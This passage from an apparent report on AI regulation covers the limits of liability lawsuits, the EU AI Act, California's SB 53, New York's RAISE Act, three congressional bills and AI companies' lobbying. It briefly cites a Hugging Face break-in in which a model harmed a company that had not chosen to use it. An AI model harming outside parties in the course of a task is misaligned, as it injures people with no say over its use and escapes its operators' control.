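Liability works after the harm, through a court, and against a company that can pay. All three conditions usually hold when a product injures many people one at a time. The early victims sue, the company learns what the fault costs, and it repairs the product before too many more people are hurt.

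Suppose an AI system causes 1,000 accidents a year, each costing its victim $1 million. If every victim sues and wins, the company expects to pay $1 billion a year, so it would spend $500 million to prevent the accidents. A rare catastrophe might do just as much damage on average, but the company can lose no more than it is worth. Like the $50 billion company in the earlier example, it would therefore turn down a safeguard worth far more to everyone else than to itself.

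Higher damages would not help, because the company could not pay them. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested punishing near misses instead. If a fault causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk, while the company can still pay. This could apply to incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. It works only if a warning accident happens first and a judge can estimate how much worse it might have been. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect their safeguards.

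Widely shared harms are also hard to sue over. If AI slowly made a country's politics more hostile, no single voter could show how much she had lost or which company was to blame. The 2026 cases against Meta concerned children with diagnosable problems and consumers whom the company had misled. Someone whose neighbour has grown angrier after years on Facebook has no comparable claim, so lawsuits do little for social alignment.

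Lawsuits can also discourage companies from learning about faults. Olson expects records of internal warnings and tests to shape what judges and juries decide about AI. AI developers keep far more of these records than Facebook did, and their executives will find it hard to plead ignorance because they have warned publicly of catastrophe. A cautious lawyer might advise the company to fix its faults, or advise its staff to write less down, as Instagram's staff had discussed doing. Laws that require testing and reporting would limit how much companies could leave unrecorded.

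### What AI developers must already do

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Every developer must document its models and publish a summary of what it trained them on. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that this group includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater, which would be about $600 million for a company with OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2025.

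Developers could show they complied with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, saying the code went beyond the Act. Refusing was legal, but Meta still has to obey the Act.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who warn about catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for a repeat violation in New York. ChatGPT's advertising alone brings in $1 million about every nine hours, at the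 rate OpenAI reported in August.

One important change under the state laws is that a developer in California now breaks the law if it ignores its published framework. But the developer still writes the framework, and can weaken it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. In February, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, California's law was already in force and did not prevent the change.

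### Three proposals in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most powerful AI, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of powerful models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

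| Proposal | Main difference | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Representative Lori Trahan | The least prescriptive | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Approval comes only before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators work inside companies, and developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

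The SAFE AI Act comes closest to filling the gaps that lawsuits leave. Its liability rule would cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face, where a model harmed a company that had not chosen to use it. Government evaluators could look at models before anyone outside the developer had access to them, and the developer could not dismiss these evaluators as it can dismiss METR. The draft would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, so that no company would have to slow down alone.

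Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, may come after a developer has already used a dangerous model inside the company for months, a weakness Apollo Research also identified in tests of finished models. It would still let the government act before customers or strangers were harmed, which a court awarding damages cannot do.

### What companies ask lawmakers for

A company's lobbying is good evidence of what it would do voluntarily, because nobody forces it to support or oppose a rule. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes and let the state sue them if they failed. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, then said the revised bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

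Anthropic asked that the state punish companies for catastrophes they had caused, but have much less power to act against poor precautions beforehand. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best, so companies should be free to find out. That is a sensible reason for flexibility, but the proposal relies on liability for the kind of disaster that a company could not pay for.

Anthropic supported SB 53 the following year, and OpenAI has called for shared standards on when developers should slow down. Industry money has funded both sides of the debate over regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million and favours lighter, national rules. Meta has put tens of millions of dollars into its own groups. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million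 to a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

Then in October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's bill, outside evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

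A high standard of proof protects developers from the real danger that officials will block a model for political reasons. But Anthropic often cannot tell whether its own model has crossed a danger threshold, so the government will rarely be able to prove to a judge that a catastrophe is imminent. A better guide to what the company is willing to accept will be whether the revised bill lets the government enforce Amodei's proposed speed limit before it has such proof.
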